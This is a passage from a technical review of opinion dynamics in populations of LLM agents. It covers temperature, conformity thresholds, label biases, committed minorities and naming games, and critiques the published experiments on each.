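Near T = 0 the agent always gives the higher-scoring reply, and at very high temperatures it tosses a coin. Suppose that at T = 1 an agent states A 99% of the time after reading one panel and 70% of the time after reading another:

| Setting | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.2 | over 99.9% | 98.6% |
| T = 1 | 99% | 70% |
| T = 2 | 91% | 60% |
| T = 1, with p = 0.3 of replies replaced by coin tosses | 84% | 64% |

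When p is 0.3, coin tosses prevent any panel from persuading the agent more than 85% of the time. Temperature sets no such limit, because a large enough difference in scores outweighs it. Lowering the temperature also turns a slight lean into near certainty, which removing coin tosses can't do. Unlike both, the original model's ε affects an agent only when its panel is split.

If an agent follows the tanh curve with majority force β at T = 1, dividing its scores by T changes the majority force to β/T. A large population whose agents read the whole list should then leave an even split when T falls below β. For agents with β = 2, either raising T to 1.5 or replacing a third of the replies with coin tosses reduces the slope at an even split to 1.33. However, the population settles at about 89% for one stance with the higher T and 76% with the coin tosses.

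Real agents don't always follow the division rule. De Marzo and colleagues measured the response curves of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The rule predicts that β falls fivefold over that range, but the curves almost coincided. This may be because most of the randomness comes from the order of the stances in the list, while the reply to any particular list is nearly certain.

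In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature from 0.05 to 2.0 in a game where agents try to settle on a shared word. One agent proposes a word, and another answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, both keep only that word. Otherwise, the listener adds the word to its list unless it is already there. Among 150 agents, the highest temperature made consensus about four times slower for Llama 3.1 8B but had no measurable effect on Mistral 7B. Phi-3 14B was slowest at the lowest temperature, where its agents collected about 30 words each and still hadn't agreed when the run ended. The researchers warn against treating temperature as a universal noise setting.

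### Debates between eleven agents

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) tests how temperature affects agreement in small groups. Each agent first answers alone. In every later round, all agents read a list of the others' latest answers and are prompted to update their own. They either choose between two neutral symbols, such as O and I, or decide whether Jane or John should do a task. Neither choice has a correct answer.

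The eleven models were three sizes each of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, two Mistral models, two versions of Qwen3 235B, and DeepSeek V3. Okawa varied the temperature and a token bias, a number added directly to the score of one option, and measured the size of the final lead, |m|. At low temperatures, groups became nearly unanimous even with a weak token bias, while at high temperatures they did so only with a strong one.

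Okawa explains this with an equation from the physics of magnets. Writing q for the number of visible peers, the collective opinion in the next round is on average

m(t + 1) = tanh[(λqm(t) + h)/T],

where λ is the agents' conformity and h is their preference for one option, including the token bias. With no preference, an even split becomes unstable when λq/T exceeds 1. This is the same threshold as β = 1, with λq/T as the majority force.

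However, a low temperature would produce near-unanimity even if the agents ignored each other. With λ = 0, the equation becomes m = tanh(h/T), so a preference that splits the group 60 to 40 at T = 1.2 splits it 99 to 1 at T = 0.1. A map of |m| against temperature and token bias is therefore not enough to show that the agents influence one another.

Changes between rounds are better evidence, because the agents give their first answers independently. Okawa fitted the equation to these changes and found positive conformity for the Llama models, the base version of Qwen3 and especially DeepSeek. At low temperatures, groups of Llama 3.1 405B moved from a moderate bias to near-complete agreement within a few rounds. The fitted conformity was negative for the GPT-4.1 models, so their agreement at low temperatures probably came mostly from sharpened preferences.

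Okawa also tested groups on more realistic tasks, including one where ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended investments. Below T = 0.5, they quickly agreed on portfolios dominated by US stocks. This bias weakened at higher temperatures, and Okawa describes the change as sharp. But in a later version of the experiment, where agents remembered only one round, the group was still far from disorder at T = 1.5, with a bias of 0.92 out of 1.

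The most convincing test of the equation used groups of three agents at T = 1.2. Okawa estimated λ and h from groups of identical models, then predicted how groups mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek would behave. The predictions were close. The final m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical groups, but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. Okawa attributes the weaker agreement to averaging different response curves, which makes the combined curve less steep. Some of the reduction may also come from the models' differing preferences cancelling out.

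### Why small groups change gradually

Okawa describes the results as a crossover, a transition blurred by the small number of agents. A calculation shows how strong the blurring should be. Suppose agents with no preference follow the tanh curve, see everyone else and update one at a time. Their average lead |m| over a long run is:

| Majority force β | 11 agents | 1,000 agents | Infinite population |
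|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With eleven agents, the average lead doesn't change sharply at β = 1. Even agents who choose by coin toss have an average lead of 0.25, because eleven agents can't split evenly and they split seven to four or wider more than half the time. With 1,000 agents, most of the change occurs between β = 1.0 and β = 1.2. Okawa's results are compatible with an underlying threshold, but a group of eleven is too small to show that one exists.

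### Fewer visible peers

Okawa also reduced the number of peers whose answers each agent could see, which is the closest published experiment to varying q. On the symbol task, groups whose agents saw fewer peers finished with a smaller lead |m|, averaged over 20 runs per setting. Okawa reports this as a trend at fixed settings and doesn't locate a threshold for each number of peers.

The result suggests that larger panels make agreement easier. The q-voter model predicts the opposite with its original noise ε, and also with independence when there are more than three peers. The result is consistent with majority-following, the tanh curve applied to a small panel, and the anticonformity version of the q-voter model. The evidence is limited, partly because Okawa's account of these tests is inconsistent. Okawa lists prompts that make agents more sycophantic among the changes that weaken agreement,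 although such prompts should raise λ and strengthen agreement.

The trend also doesn't show whether peers' influence adds up. It does in Okawa's equation, where ten peers who hold A have ten times as much influence as one, whereas the tanh curve used so far depends only on the share of peers who hold A. Based on the earlier small-panel thresholds, going from three peers to ten should more than quadruple the critical temperature if influence adds up, but raise it by only about 30% if only the share matters. Measuring the critical temperature for both panel sizes could easily distinguish these two possibilities.

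Influence doesn't add up in this way for long lists. De Marzo and colleagues varied the population from 20 to 500 agents for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, and the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly. If influence added up, the force would have become about 25 times as strong.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* provides a second comparison, in which seven agents judge whether news claims are true. When agents simply read their neighbours' answers, with no formula weighting them, increasing the number of neighbours from two to six shortened the time to consensus for all three models:

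| Neighbours | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 rounds | 6.9 rounds | 6.7 rounds |
| 4 | 6.2 rounds | 5.7 rounds | 5.6 rounds |
| 6 | 5.4 rounds | 5.0 rounds | 5.1 rounds |

The agents were arranged in a ring, so giving each one more neighbours also reduced the number of steps a stance had to travel. Part of the gain in speed may therefore be unrelated to how agents respond to a panel. The study also reports wider agreement with more neighbours, but some of its figures are impossible. For example, it gives an average majority share of 0.55 for GPT-3.5 with two neighbours, but a majority of seven agents is at least four, or 0.57.

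### Small models on a grid

De Nobili used larger populations and measured neighbours' influence separately from preference. Identical agents stood on a square grid whose edges wrapped around. The program picked one at random, told it the yes/no states of its four nearest neighbours and asked which state it would like. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B and Mistral 7B. The grids held between 100 and 576 agents, or up to 1,225 for Mistral, and the study used about a billion model replies. In half the runs, De Nobili swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" throughout, to expose any preference for one word.

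Let k be the number of neighbours holding "yes" minus the number holding "no". De Nobili fitted the replies with

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(h + Jk))),

where J is the influence of each neighbour and h is the preference for a word. This is the tanh curve with a preference added, and β is 4J because there are four neighbours.

At the lowest temperature, Llama had a J of about 0.35 and an h of about 2.8, so an agent whose neighbours all held the other word would still choose its preferred word about 94% of the time. Phi-4-mini hardly responded to its neighbours at any temperature. Its preference fell from about 2.7 to nearly zero by T = 0.3, so its population went from almost complete agreement to near disorder without the agents influencing each other. Mistral's J was between 0.1 and 0.2, with large uncertainty, and its preference remained substantial throughout. De Nobili concludes that preference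 rather than influence produced most of the agreement.

Llama's J of 0.35 corresponds to a β of 1.4. If its agents had no preference, this would be just enough for agreement in a fully mixed population with fresh panels of four, where the threshold is a β of 1.29. The same agents would stay divided on a square grid, where the Ising model's threshold is a J of 0.44, or a β of about 1.76.

### When an exponent matches by coincidence

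Physicists identify a transition by measuring how a population's behaviour changes with its size, a method called finite-size scaling. De Nobili applied it to the susceptibility, which here is the number of agents times the variance of |m|, divided by the temperature. The susceptibility doesn't depend on population size when agents are independent, but near a genuine threshold it grows with population size, because distant agents begin to change together and the whole population swings more widely. In the Ising model on a square grid, its peak grows as L^1.75, where L is the grid's side length.

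| Model | Measured exponent | Growth of the peak when L doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 2.0 times |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.75 ± 0.13 | 3.4 times |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 4.0 times |

If the three models shared one kind of transition, their exponents would be equal. Phi-4-mini's exponent matches the Ising value exactly, but its agents barely respond to their neighbours, so distant agents cannot become correlated. De Nobili therefore calls the match a coincidence and attributes it to how steeply the preference falls with temperature.

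That explanation seems incomplete, because independent agents with the same preference would give the same peak on every grid, however steeply the preference falls. Differences between runs can make the peak grow. Suppose that no agent influences another, but half the runs settle at |m| = 0.5 and half at 0.8. The variance across all runs, multiplied by the number of agents N, is then about 0.555 + 0.0225N. Between grids of 10 by 10 and 24 by 24, this grows roughly as the side length to the power 1.8, which De Nobili's data couldn't distinguish from the Ising model's 1.75. On much larger grids the exponent would approach 2 and no longer resemble the Ising value.

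The same effect probably explains Mistral's exponent. At T = 1.2, m was about 1 in runs with the original labels and about −0.5 in runs with swapped labels. De Nobili pooled the two sets of runs, which gives |m| a variance of about 0.06 at any grid size. The susceptibility therefore grows in proportion to N, or L². For the 35 by 35 grid this comes to about 64, not far from the reported value of roughly 80. De Nobili attributes the growth to ordinary independent fluctuations, but those would leave the susceptibility constant.

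### Why the two studies differ

Model size can't fully explain why Okawa found noticeable conformity and De Nobili found so little, because both tested Llama 3.1 8B. On the task with Jane and John, Okawa's Llama models showed almost no preference and clearly positive conformity. On De Nobili's grid, the preference was about eight times the influence of one neighbour.

The labels are a likely cause, since "yes" and "no" distorted the response curve in De Marzo and colleagues' list experiments. The prompts also differ. Okawa's agents read other agents' answers and are told to update their own, which may suggest that the answers are relevant. De Nobili's agents learn their neighbours' states and say which state they would like, with no hint that the two are connected. Okawa's agents also usually saw ten peers instead of four. No published experiment seems to have changed these factors one at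 a time, though doing so with a single model would take fairly few resources.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) supports De Nobili's conclusion with a different method. Dhayalkar measured the stated confidence of eight models of up to 9 billion parameters in a claim before and after they read one peer's view, then used the changes to simulate 10,000 agents on different networks. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the outcome, which depended on each model's own drift and the wording of the messages. These agents reported a degree of confidence rather than choosing between two stances, so the result doesn't directly test the q-voter threshold.

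### What would count as a transition

A more reliable test than a single exponent uses the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote averages over a long run or many runs. In a large population, U is near 0 in disorder and near 2/3 when one stance has a lasting lead. As the population grows, U rises on the ordered side of a threshold and falls on the disordered side, so curves for different sizes cross near the threshold. In *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice* (2026), for example, the curves for cubes with sides of 4, 6, 8 and 10 cross near a temperature of 4.51.

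The value of U at the crossing also helps identify the kind of transition. *Mean-field approximation and phase transitions in an Ising-voter model* (2025) mixes agents who follow the tanh rule with agents who copy a neighbour and finds a value of 0.28 ± 0.01. The theory for a fully mixed Ising population gives about 0.27.

Independent agents who share a preference produce no such crossing, because their U rises toward 2/3 as the population grows at every temperature where the preference isn't zero. This test would therefore distinguish a real threshold from the preference-driven changes on De Nobili's grid. No published experiment on LLM agents seems to report a crossing.

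Even a weak preference for one label could bias the test in large populations. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had GPT-4o agents settle on "Dog" or "Cat" as the name for something. With eight agents, either word could win, but with 800, a slight preference made "Cat" win consistently. Tanaka describes this as a finite-size crossover too. An experimenter who adds agents to sharpen a threshold may therefore find that the preference determines the outcome, unless the program swaps the labels at every update.

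Small populations can also agree when theory predicts they should stay divided. For the word game, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues derived a threshold from two measured rates: how often a listener accepts a word already on its list (π) and how often it accepts a new word (φ). When two words compete, an even split should be unstable if 3π − 2φ is above 1. Phi-3 at T = 2.0 was just below this threshold, with a π of about 0.30 and a φ near zero, but its 150 agents still reached consensus. According to the equations, a small lead would shrink by only about 2% per round at those rates, and chance can easily overcome that shrinkage in a group of that size.

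*Physics of Agents* (2026) looks for the threshold in a model fitted to communities of LLM agents. It adds a temperature to the fitted model and defines the critical temperature as the one at which the lead fluctuates most. For every combination of dataset and model, the fitted communities lay below the average critical temperature, on the ordered side. This temperature is a parameter of the fitted model, not the sampling temperature, so the result doesn't show that raising the sampling temperature would make real agents disordered.

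Looking for a crossing would take fewer rounds in a fully mixed population than on a grid. At the threshold, the number of rounds before the starting state stops mattering grows roughly in proportion to N on a grid, but roughly in proportion to √N in a fully mixed population that follows the tanh curve. For 1,000 agents, that means about 1,000 rounds on a grid and about 30 in a fully mixed population, apart from constant factors. Populations of 100, 400 and 1,600 agents would cover a sixteenfold range of sizes, nearly three times the range of De Nobili's Llama and Phi-4-mini grids.

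## What happens to the threshold when the model prefers one stance?

The q-voter formulas treat the two stances as interchangeable, but LLM agents rarely do, as De Nobili's grid showed. If agents lean toward A, a population that starts evenly split drifts toward A at any noise level, so the even split is no longer an equilibrium. There can still be a threshold, but it separates conditions where a population already on B can stay there from conditions where it can't.

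### The two-state boundary

In their study of meaningful stances, De Marzo and colleagues fitted the replies with

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β is the majority force and h is the agent's bias, positive if it prefers A. An agent with h = 0.1 is undecided when 55% of its peers hold B, not when they are evenly split. If every agent sees all the others, a large population comes to rest where

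m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Without a bias, the even split becomes unstable when β passes 1. With a bias of only 0.05, a population that starts evenly split settles at 59% A for β = 0.8, 75% for β = 1 and 87% for β = 1.2. The threshold has become a crossover, in which the majority grows gradually as β passes 1.

A B majority can survive only if the equation also has a stable solution at negative m. When it does, an unstable solution lies between the B state and the A state and separates the starting points that lead to each. As h rises, the stable B state and the unstable solution move toward each other and finally merge. At the merger the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the diagonal, so its slope there is 1. The slope at a resting state is β(1 − m²), which puts the merger at m = −s, with s = √(1 − 1/β). Substituting this into the equation gives the largest bias against which a majority can hold:

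h_c = s − artanh(s)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 1.2, s is 0.408 and h_c is 0.408 − 0.361, or about 0.05. For β = 2, s is 0.707 and h_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. If β is below 1, no majority can hold against any bias.

| β | h_c | At the boundary, how often an agent picks its preferred stance when its peers are evenly split | Smallest lasting majority for the other stance |
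|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 53% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% | 93% |

Agents with a strong majority force can therefore keep each other on a stance that almost none of them would choose if their peers were evenly split. At β = 4, the population can stay on B even if an agent with evenly split peers would pick A 98% of the time.

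Inside the boundary, the outcome depends on the starting split. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a large population goes to A unless more than about 60% of agents start with B. Above that share, it settles at about 96% B. In a finite population this B majority is metastable, so random fluctuations eventually end it. The expected wait, calculated from the size of those fluctuations, is tens of thousands of rounds for 50 agents and a few hundred for 20.

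### Smaller panels make the disfavoured stance harder to hold

The formula for h_c assumes that agents read everyone's stance. If they instead apply the same curve to a fresh panel of q peers, h_c must be calculated by averaging over all possible panels, as with the unbiased threshold. At β = 2, h_c is about 0.07 for panels of three and 0.17 for panels of seven, compared with 0.27 when agents read everyone's stance. The majority in a small panel is often weaker than in the whole population, and the agent's own preference then prevails.

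Under the unanimity rule, panel size works the other way. Muslim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-disordering dynamics of the q-voter model under random external bias*, studied the q-voter model with independence, but let independent agents favour one stance. Solving their equation for the point where the disfavoured majority disappears gives the highest probability of independence, p, at which a large population can keep it:

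| Independent choices that go to the favoured stance | q = 3 | q = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 52% | 0.288 | 0.117 |
| 60% | 0.219 | 0.097 |
| 100% | 0.111 | 0.054 |

A 52-to-48 preference for one stance is hard to notice in a single agent, but it lowers the threshold for panels of three by more than a tenth. Panels of seven have a lower threshold even without a preference, but a preference changes it less. When the preference is very slight and panels have six or more members, a near-even split can also be a third stable state.

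The last row conflicts with Muslim and colleagues' claim that a population always reaches consensus on the favoured stance if every independent choice goes to it. The claim is true of a finite population given unlimited time. But their solution for q = 2 contains the square root of 1 − 9p, so a second resting state exists when p is below 1/9. At p = 0.05, a large population that starts with less than 44% on the favoured stance settles at about 6%.

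A bias can also enter through split panels, as in the variant of Pradhan and colleagues where A holders and B holders reverse with different probabilities. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, so that split panels favour B. When almost every agent holds A, only the A holders' probability matters, so consensus on A is stable when 0.3 is below 1/q, the same condition as in the unbiased model. This holds for panels of three but not of four. The preference does affect how many agents must start on A to reach that consensus. With panels of three, more than 87.5% must.

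### One hundred pairs of opinions

De Marzo and colleagues tested the two-state boundary with nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Their 100 pairs of opinions were mostly political, such as open versus closed borders, but six were harmless, such as pizza versus pasta. Each run used 50 agents and the same kind of list prompt as the experiments with meaningless letters.

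The clearest example is Gemma 3 27B choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", which the researchers ran 25 times from each of seven starting splits. From an even split, the agents always moved to gender self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each stance, and when 90% did, nearly all runs ended there. The same model always moved to renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when a large majority started with fossil fuels. Llama 3.1 8B also reached only one outcome on the gender pair, so whether the starting split changes the outcome depends on both the model and the topic.

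The researchers then measured β and h for every combination and compared them with h_c. More than 60% of the pairs fell inside the two-state region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the boundary, they drew 20 pairs at random for each model and ran each pair ten times, starting with 95% of agents on the disfavoured opinion. Populations inside the predicted region mostly stayed with the disfavoured opinion, and those outside it switched to the preferred one.

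Measuring individual agents first and predicting the population from them worked here. The prediction came from the response curve and required no fitting to the population's behaviour. The experiment does not test the q-voter model, though, because every agent read the whole list and nothing corresponded to a panel of q peers.

Five wordings of the prompt all produced a tanh curve, but β and h shifted enough between wordings to move some pairs across the boundary. The bias tended to shrink as the group grew, while the majority force did not, so larger groups may be slightly more likely to stay on an opinion their members disfavour. Different models tended to have biases in the same direction, so mixing them would cancel less of the preference than one might hope.

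### Adding committed agents and taking them away

A population inside the two-state region can change sides if enough committed agents join it. These agents always state the same stance, whatever their peers do. Suppose there are z committed agents for A per regular agent. The regular agents then see a collective opinion of (m + z)/(1 + z) instead of m. Putting this into the tanh equation shows that they behave like a population without committed agents, but with

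β′ = β/(1 + z) and h′ = z + h(1 + z).

The committed agents both add a bias and weaken the regular agents' influence on each other. A population on B tips to A when h′ exceeds the h_c that belongs to β′. This is equivalent to the condition that De Marzo and colleagues derive. For β = 2 it gives:

| Regular agents' bias toward the promoted stance | Committed agents needed per 100 regular agents | Share of the whole population |
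|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 4 | 4% |
| +0.1 | 11 | 10% |
| 0 | 19 | 16% |
| −0.1 | 28 | 22% |
| −0.2 | 40 | 28% |

All five populations would keep their new majority after the committed agents left, because a bias of 0.2 is within the limit of 0.27. With a bias of −0.3, enough committed agents could still force the change, but the population would drift back once they left.

For the gender pair, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to 50 regular Gemma agents, and the new majority persisted after they removed the committed agents. For renewable against non-renewable energy, they added 225 committed agents, more than four for every regular agent. The population moved away from renewable energy but returned to it when they removed the committed agents.

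They also traced a hysteresis loop by changing the committed group in steps, from 30 agents on one side to 30 on the other and back. In the middle of the range, which opinion held the majority depended on the direction of the change. Across models and opinion pairs, the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones.

The loops are weaker evidence than the experiments in which the committed agents left. At each step the program made 50 updates and then averaged over the next 25, so each regular agent answered only about one and a half times. In that time, a population moving freely toward a new resting state covers less than four fifths of the distance. It would therefore lag behind the changes and trace a narrow loop even with only one resting state. Repeating part of the sweep with ten times as many updates per step would show how much of the loop remains.

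### Agents that meet in pairs

Most other experiments on bias and committed minorities use a naming game, in which agents meet two at a time and try to choose the same word. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), each agent remembered its last five meetings, including both agents' choices and its own score. Agents gained 100 points when they matched and lost 50 when they didn't. Although the prompt did not mention a wider population, groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters agreed on one, and did so within 15 rounds for three of the four models.

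These agents remember past meetings instead of consulting a panel, but the effect is much the same. Suppose an agent responds only to how many of the last H labels it heard were A. Once the population has settled, each remembered label is A with the same probability, as in a fresh panel of H peers. The resting states are therefore the same, and so is the threshold at which an even split becomes unstable. The population does change more slowly, because an agent that hears one label per round needs about H rounds to replace everything in its memory. An experimenter could therefore vary q by changing the memory length.

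The classical word game is similarly linked to the unanimity rule. A listener that knows only word A adds B to its list on first hearing it. If the next word it hears is also B, it drops A; if it hears A, it drops B. Converting the listener therefore takes two speakers who agree, as with a panel of two, but it hears them one after the other. LLM listeners depart from this rule through what De Nobili and colleagues call "repaints" and "missed collapses". In a repaint, the listener adopts an unknown word at once, so one speaker is enough. In a missed collapse, it rejects a word already on its list, so conversion takes more than two speakers. If every listener accepted every word, the game would reduce to copying one peer. In their condition for an unstable even split, 3π − 2φ > 1, the left side would then equal 1, as expected for a voter model with no drift.

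The comparison fails when the order of an agent's memories affects its choice. In the experiments of Ashery and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had no significant preference between Q and M in its first two choices, but by the third it chose M 56% of the time. An agent that had heard one Q and one M, and had played the opposite letter each time, next chose M 85% of the time if it had heard Q first and 55% of the time if it had heard M first. A panel formula treats both memories as the same tie. Here they produce a preference for M that testing an agent with no memory would not reveal, and this preference was enough to make populations settle on M more often.

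### When the group is large enough, the preference decides

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended this game to much larger groups. With five remembered meetings and two words, an agent's memory has only 1,365 possible states. They extracted the model's probability of choosing each word in every state and used those probabilities to simulate the population. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words. According to a university summary by Quadir, the simulations had up to a million agents.

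Interaction could amplify a preference, create one or reverse it. Individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same tendencies on "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations favoured "her", while GPT and Llama populations favoured "his". Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", yet groups of six or more favoured "gay". Flint and colleagues call such results "collective misalignment", meaning a gap between individual and group preferences, not a departure from human values.

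The larger the group, the more certain the outcome became. For GPT-4o on "White" and "African", the chance that "African" won was:

| Agents | Chance that "African" wins |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Tanaka derives a formula for this effect in a simplified game where a speaker says one label and the listener shifts its belief toward that label by a fraction α. If speakers have a slight bias h, the favoured label wins among N agents with probability of about 1/(1 + e^(−Nh/α)). With α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, a bias that makes an undecided speaker say the favoured label 50.25% of the time, the label should win 73% of games among 20 agents and practically all games among 200.

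In Tanaka's game, the population tends toward agreement at every group size, and only the winner becomes more predictable as the group grows. On a graph of outcomes against group size, this could look like a transition. With α = 1 and no bias, the game becomes the plain voter model, which has no threshold.

Flint and colleagues calculated which agreements are stable in very large populations. In most cases, consensus was stable on both words, which corresponds to being inside the two-state boundary, or only on the favoured word, which corresponds to being outside it. But when Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable, so large populations never agreed. Agents that follow the tanh curve can't behave this way at a high β, so the extra information in an agent's memory can change more than how fast agents converge.

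### How small can a committed minority be?

Ashery and colleagues let a population agree on one of two letters and then added agents committed to the other. The smallest group that overturned the agreement ranged from 2% of the population for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Overturning the favoured letter took more committed agents than overturning the other one, as the tanh calculation predicts. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the disfavoured letter even without committed agents.

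For most of the models, these figures are the group sizes needed to succeed within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time. Passaro and colleagues reused Flint and colleagues' response tables to simulate 10,000 agents for up to 100,000 rounds, and looked for the smallest committed fraction that succeeded in half of the runs. The table gives the median over the pairs of words, with committed agents placed at random.

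| Model | Favoured word, everyone can meet | Disfavoured word, everyone can meet | Favoured word, four fixed neighbours | Disfavoured word, four fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% | 42% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% | 13% | 10% |

For Llama, 20 committed agents in 10,000 typically overturned an agreement on the disfavoured word. The medians exclude the Llama agreements that collapsed without any committed agents.

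The threshold also depends on which agents interact. GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations were easier to overturn when each agent had only four fixed neighbours, while Llama populations using their favoured word were harder to overturn. On a network where a few agents had very many neighbours, the median minority needed to overturn the population was 3% when the committed agents held those positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours.

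Fixed neighbours could even change the preferred outcome. Large GPT-4o populations always settled on "she" over "he" when everyone could meet, but almost always on "he" with four fixed neighbours. Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet, but always did with four fixed neighbours. That agreement disappeared when the program reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, so it depended on repeated contact with the same agents. A bias measured in one arrangement therefore may not hold in another.

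### Whose convention wins in a mixed population?

*Who Is the Influencer?* mixes models of different strength from one family. Its main experiment used eight agents from each of three models, one large, one medium and one small. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter word, and its agents started with that word repeated 20 times in memory. In all seven families, the strongest model's word won most often. With only two models, the larger one won 67% to 83% of games. When three models of similar size from different families competed, none had a clear advantage.

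The paper attributes this to the stronger models' tendency to exaggerate the majority in their memory, which amounts to a steeper response curve. It estimates this tendency from the same games it tries to explain, so the agreement between the two is not an independent test. The explanation is still plausible, and a calculation with the tanh curve shows how it would work. Suppose half the agents have β = 2 and a memory full of A, and the other half have β = 1 and a memory full of B. The first half say A 98% of the time and the second half say B 88% of the time, so 55% of the labels exchanged are A.

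The steeper curve gives one label an advantage only because each agent starts with a different history. The population then behaves as if it preferred that label, although no individual agent does. If the same agents instead read everyone's current stance, as in the list experiments, they would all see an even split and neither label would have an advantage.

### Sudden changes that don't depend on q

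With independence and no preference, whether a majority fades gradually or collapses gives some information about the panel size. With a preference, it no longer does, because a majority for the disfavoured stance always collapses suddenly. With panels of three and independent choices that lean 52 to 48, the disfavoured majority shrinks to 63% as p rises to 0.288, then flips to a majority of about 75% for the other stance. Agents who follow the tanh curve and read the whole list also switch abruptly. At β = 2, raising the bias past 0.27 turns an 85% majority for one stance into a 99% majority for the other.

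The tipping points and hysteresis that De Marzo and colleagues measured are of this kind. They come from a bias, a strong majority force and the population's history. Without the bias, the same agents would show a gradual transition. Likewise, the near-certain outcomes in large naming games come from a small preference that random variation no longer obscures. No sudden change in these experiments came from a change in the number of peers consulted.

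Panel size still affects where the jumps occur, so an experimenter who wants to isolate its effect needs to remove the preference. Swapping the labels at every update does this only if the preference is small. Adding committed agents who support the disfavoured stance can also remove it. By the formulas for β′ and h′, a bias of h disappears with h/(1 − h) committed agents per regular agent, or about 11 for every 100 regular agents when the bias is 0.1. The regular agents should then behave like an unbiased population with nine tenths of their original majority force, and an even split among them should again become unstable at a definite threshold, a β of about 1.11 if they read the whole list.

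## Do LLM agents reject their peers' positions as the model's anticonformists do?

An anticonformist in the q-voter model gives up its stance when its whole panel shares that stance. But "rejecting a view" usually means keeping or hardening one's own opinion after hearing an opponent.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of opposition to conformity, and an experimenter could measure both rates. Let C be how often an agent switches when its whole panel disagrees with it, and R how often it switches when its whole panel agrees. If agents never switch when their panel is split, an even split of the population is stable when R/C is above (q − 1)/(q + 1), which is 1/2 for panels of three and 3/4 for panels of seven. Agents that resist opposing panels have a low C, but if R is zero, this only slows convergence. Because random choice also contributes to R, R is evidence of anticonformity only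 if it exceeds the rate at which the agent changes its stance when it sees no peers.

### Rejecting a peer and rejecting a panel

An agent could also reject particular peers. Suppose it treats each panel member as unfriendly with probability u, whatever that member's stance, and counts an unfriendly vote for A as a vote for B. It switches only if all the votes, counted this way, oppose its stance. If A has a small lead m, its share then grows per round by

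m[q(1 − 2u) − 1]/2^q.

Rejecting whole panels with probability u gives the same expression, so both kinds of rejection have the threshold (q − 1)/(2q). The resulting majorities differ greatly in size, though. With panels of three and u = 0.1, about 10% of the population dissents when agents reject whole panels. Only about 0.1% dissents when they reject individual peers, because an agent in the majority rarely finds three unfriendly peers in one panel.

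This equivalence holds only if unfriendly peers influence the agent as strongly as friendly ones, in the opposite direction, and if the agent redraws which peers are friendly and which are unfriendly at every update. If the same few peers stay unfriendly, the outcome depends on who is connected to whom, and a single probability can't describe it.

### Unprompted agents rarely back away

On a two-stance question, an agent that hardens its view looks the same as one that keeps it. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) avoided this problem by having agents state opinions from 0 to 100. Yang varied a neighbour's stated opinion and measured how far the agent's answer moved with it. This "coupling gain" is 0 if the agent ignores the neighbour and 1 if it fully adopts the neighbour's opinion. It was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5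 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Yang then gave each model a strong opinion and a hostile neighbour. All five models either moved closer to the neighbour's opinion or stayed where they were, so none showed backfire, which would mean moving further away. In the two models Yang checked, an impersonal number had nearly the same influence as a neighbour's opinion, so the coupling gain may measure how models respond to evidence in general more than how they respond to peers.

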